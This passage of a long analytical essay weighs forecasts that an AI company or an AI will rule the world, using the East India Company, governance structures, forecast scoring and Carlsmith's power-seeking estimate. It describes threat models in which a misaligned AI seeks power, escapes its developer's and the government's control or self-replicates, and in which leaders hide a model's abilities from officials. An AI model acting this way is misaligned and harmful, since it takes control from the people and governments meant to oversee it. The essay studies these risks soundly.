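The East India Company became a government while the Mughal Empire was breaking up. In 1757, at Plassey, about 3,000 of its troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal, who had perhaps 50,000. The company had good artillery and disciplined men, but it won mainly because of a conspiracy. Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's senior commanders, had agreed to hold back his troops, and Bengal's most powerful bankers supported the plot. The company then made Mir Jafar ruler. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect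 taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for an army that conquered more territory and numbered about 200,000 by the early nineteenth century.

The British state took control back in stages. The company ran short of money in 1772, and the following year Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to supervise its rule in India. In 1784 a government board took charge of the company's political decisions. Parliament ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its commercial business twenty years later. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territories and army. The company was dissolved in 1874.

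This history partly supports the people who fear company rule. The East India Company never had to be stronger than all of India at once. It started with a modest military advantage, found allies who expected to gain from its success, and used the income from each conquest to pay for the next. A message took around six months to reach London, so the company's officers could start a war before their own government knew about it. An AI company might get the same freedom by moving too fast for officials to follow.

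But the East India Company never ruled Britain. It depended on a charter that Parliament could change, and its directors and many of its shareholders lived within reach of British courts. Even so, the state needed 85 years, from 1773 to 1858, to take full control of the company's territories, partly because many members of Parliament had invested in it. Britain then kept those territories and ruled them directly. An AI company could similarly come to govern weaker countries that relied on it while still obeying the US government. That would fall far short of ruling the world, though the people in those countries might not see much difference.

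### If the AI takes power

In one version of the forecast, the AI itself rules, which could happen even if nobody at the company wanted power. The developers might build an AGI whose goals conflict with people's. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so the AI might seek both, and its abilities could make it hard to stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race makes this more likely. If AI development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as much time to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are also of little use if competition prevents the company from stopping.

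An AI ruler that no longer obeyed its developer would be harder for a government to restrain than a company would be. The order of 12 June worked because Anthropic's managers wanted to stay in business and could switch their models off. If the government gave the same order about such an AI, its developer might be unable to carry it out.

The paper also describes a slower way for people to lose power. Each AI does what its user wants, but competition pushes companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to AIs, until institutions no longer respond to people. Because this would happen without a takeover, people would have no such event to resist, and it would be hard to name a date when a forecast came true.

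The closest LEAP's ninth wave came to asking about an AI takeover was a question about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's probabilities for two levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow case AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

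| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are only a rough guide to the chance that an AI will rule, because they include catastrophes in which people use AI to kill and leave out takeovers in which most people survive. Comparing the rows is more useful. The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, so a forecaster who expects superintelligence soon should not use the figures for slow progress.

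### If the company's leaders take power

A company's leaders can rule only if the AI obeys them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress, considers who would give the orders. Someone has to decide the AGI's basic instructions and who can change them. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and every later system it built.

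If an intelligence explosion followed, whoever controlled the project could get far enough ahead to become a de facto world government, unless others stopped them quickly. The note suggests that the project might very quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or get its way without any force, but calls this speculative.

Forethought expects a private AGI to answer either to the chief executive or to the company's formal governance. Autocracy is likely if it answers to the chief executive. Under formal governance, the chief executive might still outwit the board, make a deal with its members, or ignore them once the AGI was running. Even if none of this happened, the largest shareholders, who represent a small part of society, would hold power over everyone else.

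Ordinary shareholders have little power in the two companies with the clearest control arrangements, so that last point doesn't fit them. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the plan in Anthropic's October filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through a joint company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if the joint company has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

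Alphabet's arrangement is simpler. It has three classes of shares, which carry one vote, ten votes and no votes per share. In 2025 its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a little over half of the votes with about 6% of the shares. Other shareholders can't outvote the founders if the two vote together, though they can sell their shares or go to court. Google's stock-market listing may therefore limit what it can do less than the critic of *AI 2027* thought. So if the fear is that one person at Google will end up in charge of an AGI, Page and Brin are better candidates than Demis Hassabis, who is an employee.

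Anthropic's plan divides power better, because nobody could control both the board and the shareholders' vote unless the trust and the founders agreed or one of them gave way. But no share structure can determine whose instructions an AI follows, or ensure that the board would find out. A handful of senior staff with the right access could therefore matter more than either the trustees or the founders.

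There is no good forecast of how likely this outcome is. The two closest forecasts, both on Metaculus, give a 6% chance of a single company dominating the world economy and a 6% chance of an AI company being a military power. Neither outcome would require the company's leaders to rule anyone.

### If the state takes over the company

Forethought considers a private company less likely to become a world government than a national project or a group of governments. The government of the company's country starts with far more physical power than the company. It can monitor the company and, once it sees that the company is becoming extremely powerful, take control by force or the threat of force. Forethought expects this to happen and worries that the result would be a government project set up hastily, with no other countries involved.

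American politicians were already discussing a mild version of this, government stakes in AI companies, in 2026. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump spoke in June of making the public a partner in the AI companies. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that when TIME asked him about taking stakes in the two companies, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Taking control of a company would be much more drastic than taking a minority stake. In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029.

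A government that took over the leading company would remove the risk of company rule but might create a worse one. It would control the AI as well as the army, the police and the courts, so nobody at home could restrain it as it had restrained the company. Other countries could still threaten war or withhold the equipment needed to make chips. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert in LEAP saw about a 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two now, China and Russia. Without rapid progress, the experts would expect hardly any change. Those who gave higher probabilities argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

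A Forethought author would prefer a coalition of democratic countries to run the first AGI project, under an interim agreement that they would have to renegotiate after some years. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain votes by creating digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible assurances that nobody would violate their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to steal the AI or attack. The author holds these views weakly. The plan would require the United States to share control of its most valuable technology, and nothing it did in 2026 suggests that it wants to.

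If the AI obeys people and the government can see what the company is doing, the state is more likely to end up with the power than the company's leaders or the AI itself. The leaders would need to keep their AI obedient and either hide its abilities or act before officials could respond. A misaligned AI would need only to escape the control of both the company and the government. The most likely dispute over a bet that "Google will rule the world" is how to count a Google that the US government has seized. If the bet treats whoever controls Google as part of Google, an American world government that ran on Google's AI would count as a win for Google, so the criteria should exclude that case in advance.

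## Checking the record of those who make the forecast

We don't yet know whether a company will rule the world, but many of the people who forecast it have also made predictions whose outcomes are now known. Anyone judging the forecast can check how those predictions turned out and what the forecasters stood to gain.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting tournaments mostly use one of two scores, and lower is better on both. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 50% gets 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of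 the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

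| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Experts (8.6%) | Someone who said 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score | −ln 0.023 = 3.77 | −ln 0.086 = 2.45 | 0.69 |

The two scores differ most when something happens that a forecaster thought almost impossible. Suppose a company takes over the world after one person gave it a 1% chance of doing so and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 9.2. Someone who had said 0% would get an infinite logarithmic score, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) explains. The logarithmic score is therefore better for forecasts of rare disasters.

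Both scores reward honest forecasts. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance gets the best expected Brier score, 0.16, by saying 20%, compared with 0.20 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic one. Neither score rewards honesty, though, if one of the possible outcomes would leave nobody to calculate it.

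A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 20 days out of 100, someone who says 20% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. Someone else might say 80% on 20 of the days, 16 of them wet, and 5% on the other 80, four of them wet. This person is just as well calibrated but has a better score, 0.07, and is more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

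Judging a forecaster's record requires knowing the probability given to each prediction. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That openness is rare, but a 48% hit rate would be excellent if the predictions were long shots and poor if they were near-certainties, and readers can't tell which they were from the hit rate alone.

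### Musk's forecasts about Google

On 19 February 2016 Elon Musk wrote to his OpenAI co-founders that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" rose every year. He thought it might not pass 50% within two or three years, but said "it likely moves past 10%". OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal fight with him.

If Musk meant the chance that DeepMind would build human-level AI by early 2019, he put it between 10% and 50%. It didn't happen, so his Brier score is between 0.01 and 0.25. A 10% forecast would not reflect badly on him, because nine out of ten events given that chance should fail to happen. But he may have meant that by 2019 a sensible person would give DeepMind more than a 10% chance of succeeding eventually, and no event could show whether he was right about that.

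Musk also wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is reasonable advice for running a company, but it suggests that his number was higher than his best guess.

Ilya Sutskever replied the same morning that the field still lacked key ideas. He later made his own mistakes, predicting in July 2017 that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots would be convincing. He had a good sense of what AI would eventually do but expected it too soon. By July 2020, only the chatbots were even close.

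Musk made his best-known forecast in two parts. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that only "immediate and dramatic action" could prevent it. On 26 December he wrote that the probability of OpenAI being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources is 0%. Not 1%." He added that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately."

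If this forecast meant a probability of exactly 0%, it would get the worst possible scores, a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 and led or shared the lead in the main public ranking of AI models at several points in 2026.

But Musk attached a condition, and OpenAI's circumstances changed. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion, according to Quartz. *Could anything but profit steer AI* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the jury in 2026 that his company had helped OpenAI build giant data centres full of very expensive computers. Going from donations to a billion dollars from Microsoft is a dramatic change in resources, though it is harder to say whether OpenAI's execution changed as much. On balance the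 forecast is void, so it counts neither for nor against Musk.

Musk's separate claim about billions per year was less accurate. OpenAI got one billion seven months later, and in 2020 it released GPT-3, which made it a leader in language models. He was right that the work would need enormous sums, but wrong about how soon.

The vague condition also made his forecast hard to prove wrong. If OpenAI had failed, he would have been right, and since it succeeded, he can say that it made the change he called for. Nine days earlier, Altman had told him about a possible deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, so he knew that a change might be coming. A condition such as "if OpenAI raises less than $1 billion by the end of 2019" would have let anyone check whether the forecast still applied.

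### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company called OpenBrain automates AI research, makes many dated predictions. Its authors published their first grades in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, they compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's, and they concluded that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

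That figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which the authors thought deserved less weight, so they averaged by category and got 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given them a higher score, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
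| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding prediction was further off than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when the authors made it. The score then rose only about a fifth as much as they predicted. The error in the last row matters most for a forecast that one company will rule the world. The authors expected one company to be clearly ahead by the end of 2025, and none was.

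A forecast's grade can depend on which version of the prediction the grader uses. The length of coding task that AI could do was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the central path of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they published, which contained an error but was the version that readers of the scenario saw.

In August 2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may come from changes in what it counted. It dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on coding, and its compute predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on schedule. These changes push the average in opposite directions, so only recalculating it with the old list could show how much AI had sped up. The group also replaced its single estimate of how much AI speeds up research with separate estimates for public and internal models,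 and left out the largest Chinese company's compute budget because it lacked data.

The group said its biggest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI, which had hardly risen in the survey it had chosen as its measure. It wondered whether it should have picked another measure. That may be true, but forecasters seldom look for a better measure after a success. The group also admitted that, contrary to the story's account of 2026, China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort and the leading American companies were not as secure as OpenBrain. It judged the story's account of early 2026, when AI takes over much of the coding, to be very accurate.

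The group still considered 12% a reasonable figure for China's share of the world's compute, though Epoch AI's estimate, which leaves out smuggled chips, was less than half that. A stricter grader might have counted the 12% figure as wrong.

The most thorough independent check is *AI 2027 tracker* (2026), by someone in Hamburg. By April it had followed 53 predictions for about a year and rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. It rated another 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The success rate is therefore 51% (27 of 53) if every prediction counts, and 87% (27 of 31) if only those with a clear verdict do.

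The tracker's author noticed that most predictions about abilities came true late, while those about danger came true early. The scenario had an AI with formidable hacking skills in early 2027, and about a year before that, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws. The tracker isn't a fully independent check, because it uses the group's own grades as a reference point and its author wants to create a sense of urgency. FutureSearch also says Mythos Preview resembles the AI in the story, but adds that the real model could not yet survive and copy itself on its own. FutureSearch worked on the original forecast, so it is also judging its own work.

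A narrower outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, looked at how well AI could use a computer. The scenario's predicted score for August 2025 was three percentage points higher than the score a model achieved on a newer version of the test at the end of September.

*AI 2027* has done well for such a detailed story, especially since its authors had said that it was faster than their median forecast. Slower progress than in the story wouldn't alone show that their forecasts were wrong. But the gap between the story and their medians makes the forecasts harder to test, because they can claim credit if events keep up with the story and point to their later medians if events fall behind.

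### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027 and a decisive advantage for whoever led. A mid-2026 scorecard graded eight of its main predictions.

| Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at much office work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Compute and algorithms keep improving at the recent rate | On track |
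| Spending on AI heads towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of the forecast |
| Open models fade and secret methods give America a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| A formal US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| Intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Aschenbrenner was right about technology and money but clearly wrong to predict that rivals would be unable to keep up. His argument for dominance depends heavily on that prediction. The scorecard put open models three to six months behind the best closed ones. Private tests suggest a somewhat longer gap, but one still well short of a lasting lead.

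One reader thought "wrong" too harsh, because the best models were still closed and investors evidently believed in their advantage. The grader partly agreed, and had promised to reopen the verdict if the gap grew beyond 18 months for two model generations in a row. The grader also refused to count Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI revenue as a success, since the most generous estimate was about $60 billion a year and he had sketched about $100 billion. The grader built the scorecard's website and wants people to visit it, but stating in advance what would change each grade is a good safeguard.

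### Why short-term success proves little here

In early 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people who follow AI to forecast how it would develop by the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
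| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The group's forecasts of test scores were mostly good, but its forecasts of AI's effects on the world were much worse. The group also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of three dangers from its models, and gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%. OpenAI raised all three, so the group's average Brier score on these questions was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to condemn anyone, but a forecast that one company's AI will rule the world is about AI's effects on the world, which the group predicted less well than test scores.

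People who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did about as well in the survey as people who expected this later, so their accuracy over one year is no reason to prefer either group's view of the next 15 years. Ajeya Cotra, whose naive projection has superintelligence arriving within a year, came third out of 421. Her rank is a reason to take her seriously, but it doesn't confirm the projection.

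The 2022 tournament gave similar evidence. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported on it, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and people's accuracy on these had almost no correlation with their beliefs about disasters by 2100. Superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. They gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on four AI benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%. Yet across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A sceptic can therefore build an excellent record by predicting no change and still miss an important change.

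Correct technical predictions are only weak evidence that one company will rule the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge first gives company rule a 4% chance, or odds of 1 to 24. AI then does very well on tests, which believers in company rule had thought 80% likely and doubters 60% likely. The judge multiplies the odds by 80/60, which makes them 1 to 18, or about 5%. The leading companies then turn out to be nearly level, which believers had thought 30% likely and doubters 70% likely. Multiplying by 30/70 makes the odds 1 to 42, or about 2%. A missed prediction about the lead can therefore outweigh a correct one about test scores, even though test scores get more attention.

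Checking calibration on rare events takes many cases. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, the probability that none happens is 82% if the forecaster is right, and still 44% if the true chance of each is 4%. It takes about 100 such events to tell the two apart with much confidence. World domination by a company has no past cases, since even the East India Company fell far short of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), finds that even forecasts of AGI have too few settled cases to check anyone's calibration.

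### Allowing for motives

People have several reasons to predict that one company will rule, and one person may have more than one of them.

In January 2018 Greg Brockman reported to Musk on OpenAI's fundraising. He wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that there was a "very large appetite for investments". An investor who believes that one company will take everything will pay a lot for a share in a company that might be the one.

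When Musk forecast that OpenAI would certainly fail, he also wrote that he saw no way forward except a major expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. OpenAI says he proposed that it become part of Tesla. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, a witness named Achiam testified that Musk told OpenAI's staff in 2018 that Tesla would speed up its own AI work and that he expected to recruit engineers who might otherwise join OpenAI. A gloomy forecast for OpenAI helped his case for both plans. But OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it was fighting him in a lawsuit.

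A forecast that one company will rule the world attracts more readers than a forecast of higher sales, so campaigners and newsletter writers can gain publicity from making one, just as companies can.

Musk's alarm seems sincere. He ended his December 2018 email by writing that he really hoped he was wrong. He sent it privately, after leaving the board, and it couldn't have raised money for him. But sincere people can still be badly calibrated, and those who want to prevent a disaster may feel that exaggerating does less harm than staying silent.

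Readers can fairly allow for a forecaster's motive by considering how likely that person would be to make the same forecast if it were false. A founder looking for investors would probably predict a huge prize either way, so the prediction should hardly change anyone's mind. A forecast that goes against the speaker's interests should count for more. The same test applies to sceptics. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who considers apocalyptic warnings dangerous, sells chips to nearly every company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and a company that fears competition regulators has good reason to deny that it could ever dominate.

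This discount applies only to claims that rest on the speaker's word. If a founder argues that AI research will speed itself up and leave rivals behind, the founder's shareholding doesn't affect whether research is speeding up. Someone judging the forecast can ignore the founder's confidence and check the argument against evidence from people with less at stake. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about. Full independence is hard to achieve, and models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of Sarma and colleagues' own report, though people directed and checked the work.

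### Forecasts that undo themselves

A forecast can fail because people believed it. Fear that Google would control AGI was one of the main reasons OpenAI was founded, and a similar fear later helped it raise money.

On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott emailed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates about OpenAI. Scott was "very, very worried" about the progress of Microsoft's competitors, according to Confino (2024). He wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief the same day, calling it a very good explanation of "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), later became a court exhibit.

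So two groups of people believed that Google was pulling away, and their response helped prevent that. But Microsoft also had ordinary commercial reasons to compete with Google, and OpenAI had been looking for large investors since 2017. We can't know whether Google would have ended up alone in the lead without that fear.

This makes such forecasts hard to score. It would be unfair to mark down someone who warned of a Google monopoly in 2015 if the warning helped prevent it, but counting every failed warning as a success would make the forecaster impossible to refute. The best evidence that a warning worked is a record, made at the time, of someone acting on it. The Microsoft email is such a record, and most failed predictions have nothing like it.

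The response to a forecast can also make a related forecast more likely to come true. OpenAI gave Google a serious competitor, and the race between them drew in more money and talent. That made rule by Google less likely, but it may also have brought AGI closer and left less time to make it safe. This would increase the risk that an AI takes power from all the companies.

A forecaster who expects people to react should give two probabilities, one if they act and one if they don't, and say in advance what counts as acting. In 2018, Musk gave only the probability if nobody acted, and OpenAI then got new money, which made his forecast impossible to test.

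## Combining the estimates into one probability

A forecaster who gives a separate probability for each condition can multiply them into a single figure, and other people can then see exactly where they disagree. For a company to rule the world by means of AGI by the end of 2040, four things have to happen:

P(company rule) = P(AGI by the end of 2040)
× P(a company builds it first, given AGI)
× P(its lead becomes decisive, given that a company is first)
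× P(nobody stops or absorbs the company, given a decisive lead)

Here a lead is decisive if the company could take over the world unless someone stopped it in time. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met.

The table applies the formula to two invented forecasters, using illustrative inputs. The believer expects an intelligence explosion at only one company, while the sceptic expects rivals to stay within months of the leader. The last column shows what the sceptic's combined probability would be after adopting the believer's figure for that row and changing nothing else.

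| | Believer | Sceptic | Ratio | Sceptic's answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2040 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.24% |
| A company is first | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.14% |
| Its lead becomes decisive | 0.6 | 0.03 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Nobody stops or absorbs it | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.81% |
| All four | 31% | 0.14% | 228 | |

The date of AGI accounts for a factor of only 1.8 in this gap, though it gets most of the public attention. The growth of the lead accounts for a factor of 20, and resistance for a factor of 6. If these two people agreed on the date, their estimates would still be more than a hundredfold apart.

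The probability that nobody stops the company needs care because it covers several outcomes. A company with a decisive lead might lose control to its AI, its leaders might rule, its government might seize it, or it might leave its power unused. The probabilities of these outcomes have to add up to 100%. If the believer's 0.6 consists of 0.35 for rule by the AI and 0.25 for rule by the leaders, the believer's 31% falls to 13% in a bet that counts only human rulers.

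To get the probability for a named company, the forecaster multiplies again by that company's share. If Google's share is one third, which is slightly higher than the evidence from 2026 suggests, the believer gives Google about a 10% chance and the sceptic 0.05%.

A judge who can't choose between the two forecasters can take a weighted average of their answers. Giving the believer's answer a weight of 10% produces a combined probability of 3.2%, nearly all of it from the believer. The combined probability falls below 1% only if the believer's weight is less than 3%.

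### Why a detailed story feels too likely

Adding a condition to a forecast can never make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the best-known experiment, in which 142 students read about Linda, a woman who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. Asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

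Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in 1983. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14% on average. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension at 0.47%, over three times as high, even though both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combination seem more likely.

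Forecasts of company rule are usually stories in which a company automates its research, hides its best model, pulls away from its rivals and outwits the government, and each event explains the next. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for showing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate its probability.

People make this error less often when they are asked for a number of cases instead of a percentage. In another of their experiments, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made the error. Charness, Karni and Levin also found the error significantly less common when people had a small incentive to answer correctly (*On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, 2009).

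The believer might imagine 1,000 possible futures. AGI arrives by 2040 in 900 of them, a company is first in 855 of those, its lead becomes decisive in 513, and it rules in 308. The sceptic needs 10,000 futures, and the counts for the same four steps are 5,000, 4,500, 135 and about 14. People who find the believer's story gripping may still hesitate to say that more than half of the 855 leads become decisive.

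### Why a long chain gives too low an answer

Multiplying can also produce a probability that is too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump passed four stages, the same method implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

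Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, used this case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People forget that if the early stages succeed, they should raise their estimates for the later ones. Once Trump had won the early contests, he was a stronger candidate than Silver had imagined in August. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%. Because of these errors, a sceptic can make any outcome look impossible by adding more stages.

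"Fallacy" is too strong a word, because the arithmetic is correct if the inputs are correct. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. One reader who had competed in a forecasting tournament recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

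Overlooked routes to company rule affect the sceptic's estimate most. The formula leaves out the possibility that a company never builds AGI but still grows too large for governments to refuse. If the sceptic gives that a 0.5% chance, the total rises from 0.14% to about 0.6%, and most of it comes from the omitted route.

Believers can misuse lists of alternative routes in the same way, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Someone who lists ten independent ways for a company to take over and gives each a modest 5% chance gets about a 40% chance that at least one happens.

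### Carlsmith's estimate and its critics

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the most closely examined calculation of this kind. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the figures that superforecasters later gave.

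| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some AI seeks power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
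| Almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| The six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. Low and high inputs gave answers from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought even this far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, with Carlsmith's 5% in between. For a three-step version, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His own answer also fell, to 69%, when he used all six steps.

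Soares also objected that Carlsmith made catastrophe depend on a chain of conditions, so that survival needed only one of them to fail. Survival could as easily be written as a chain. If it requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), an easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), multiplying the chances makes survival look only 22.5% likely. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. That is a fair answer, but critics can likewise ask whether catastrophe requires every condition in his chain.

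He agreed with Soares that the premises might be more closely linked than his numbers implied. He thought AI that had already done a trillion dollars of damage might well go on to take over completely, so he was considering raising the probability he gave that premise. Raising it from 40% to 80% would by itself increase his total from 5% to 10%.

Other reviewers had similar trouble with the format. In the discussion of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, wrote that his probabilities for the steps multiplied to 0.4%, but that he would have expected a couple of percent. The superforecasters gave 1% when they estimated the overall probability directly, five times the product of their median estimates for the steps. Not all of that gap is bias, because the product of a group's medians generally differs from the median of its members'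 products.

Even with the format fixed, people can disagree about the reasoning. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose review put the risk at 0.00002%, rejects a central part of it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines the leading arguments that AI with almost any goal would try to gain power, and finds none strong enough to support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity. If he is right, the AI itself is much less likely to rule the world, but the chance that people will use an obedient AI to rule it is about the same.

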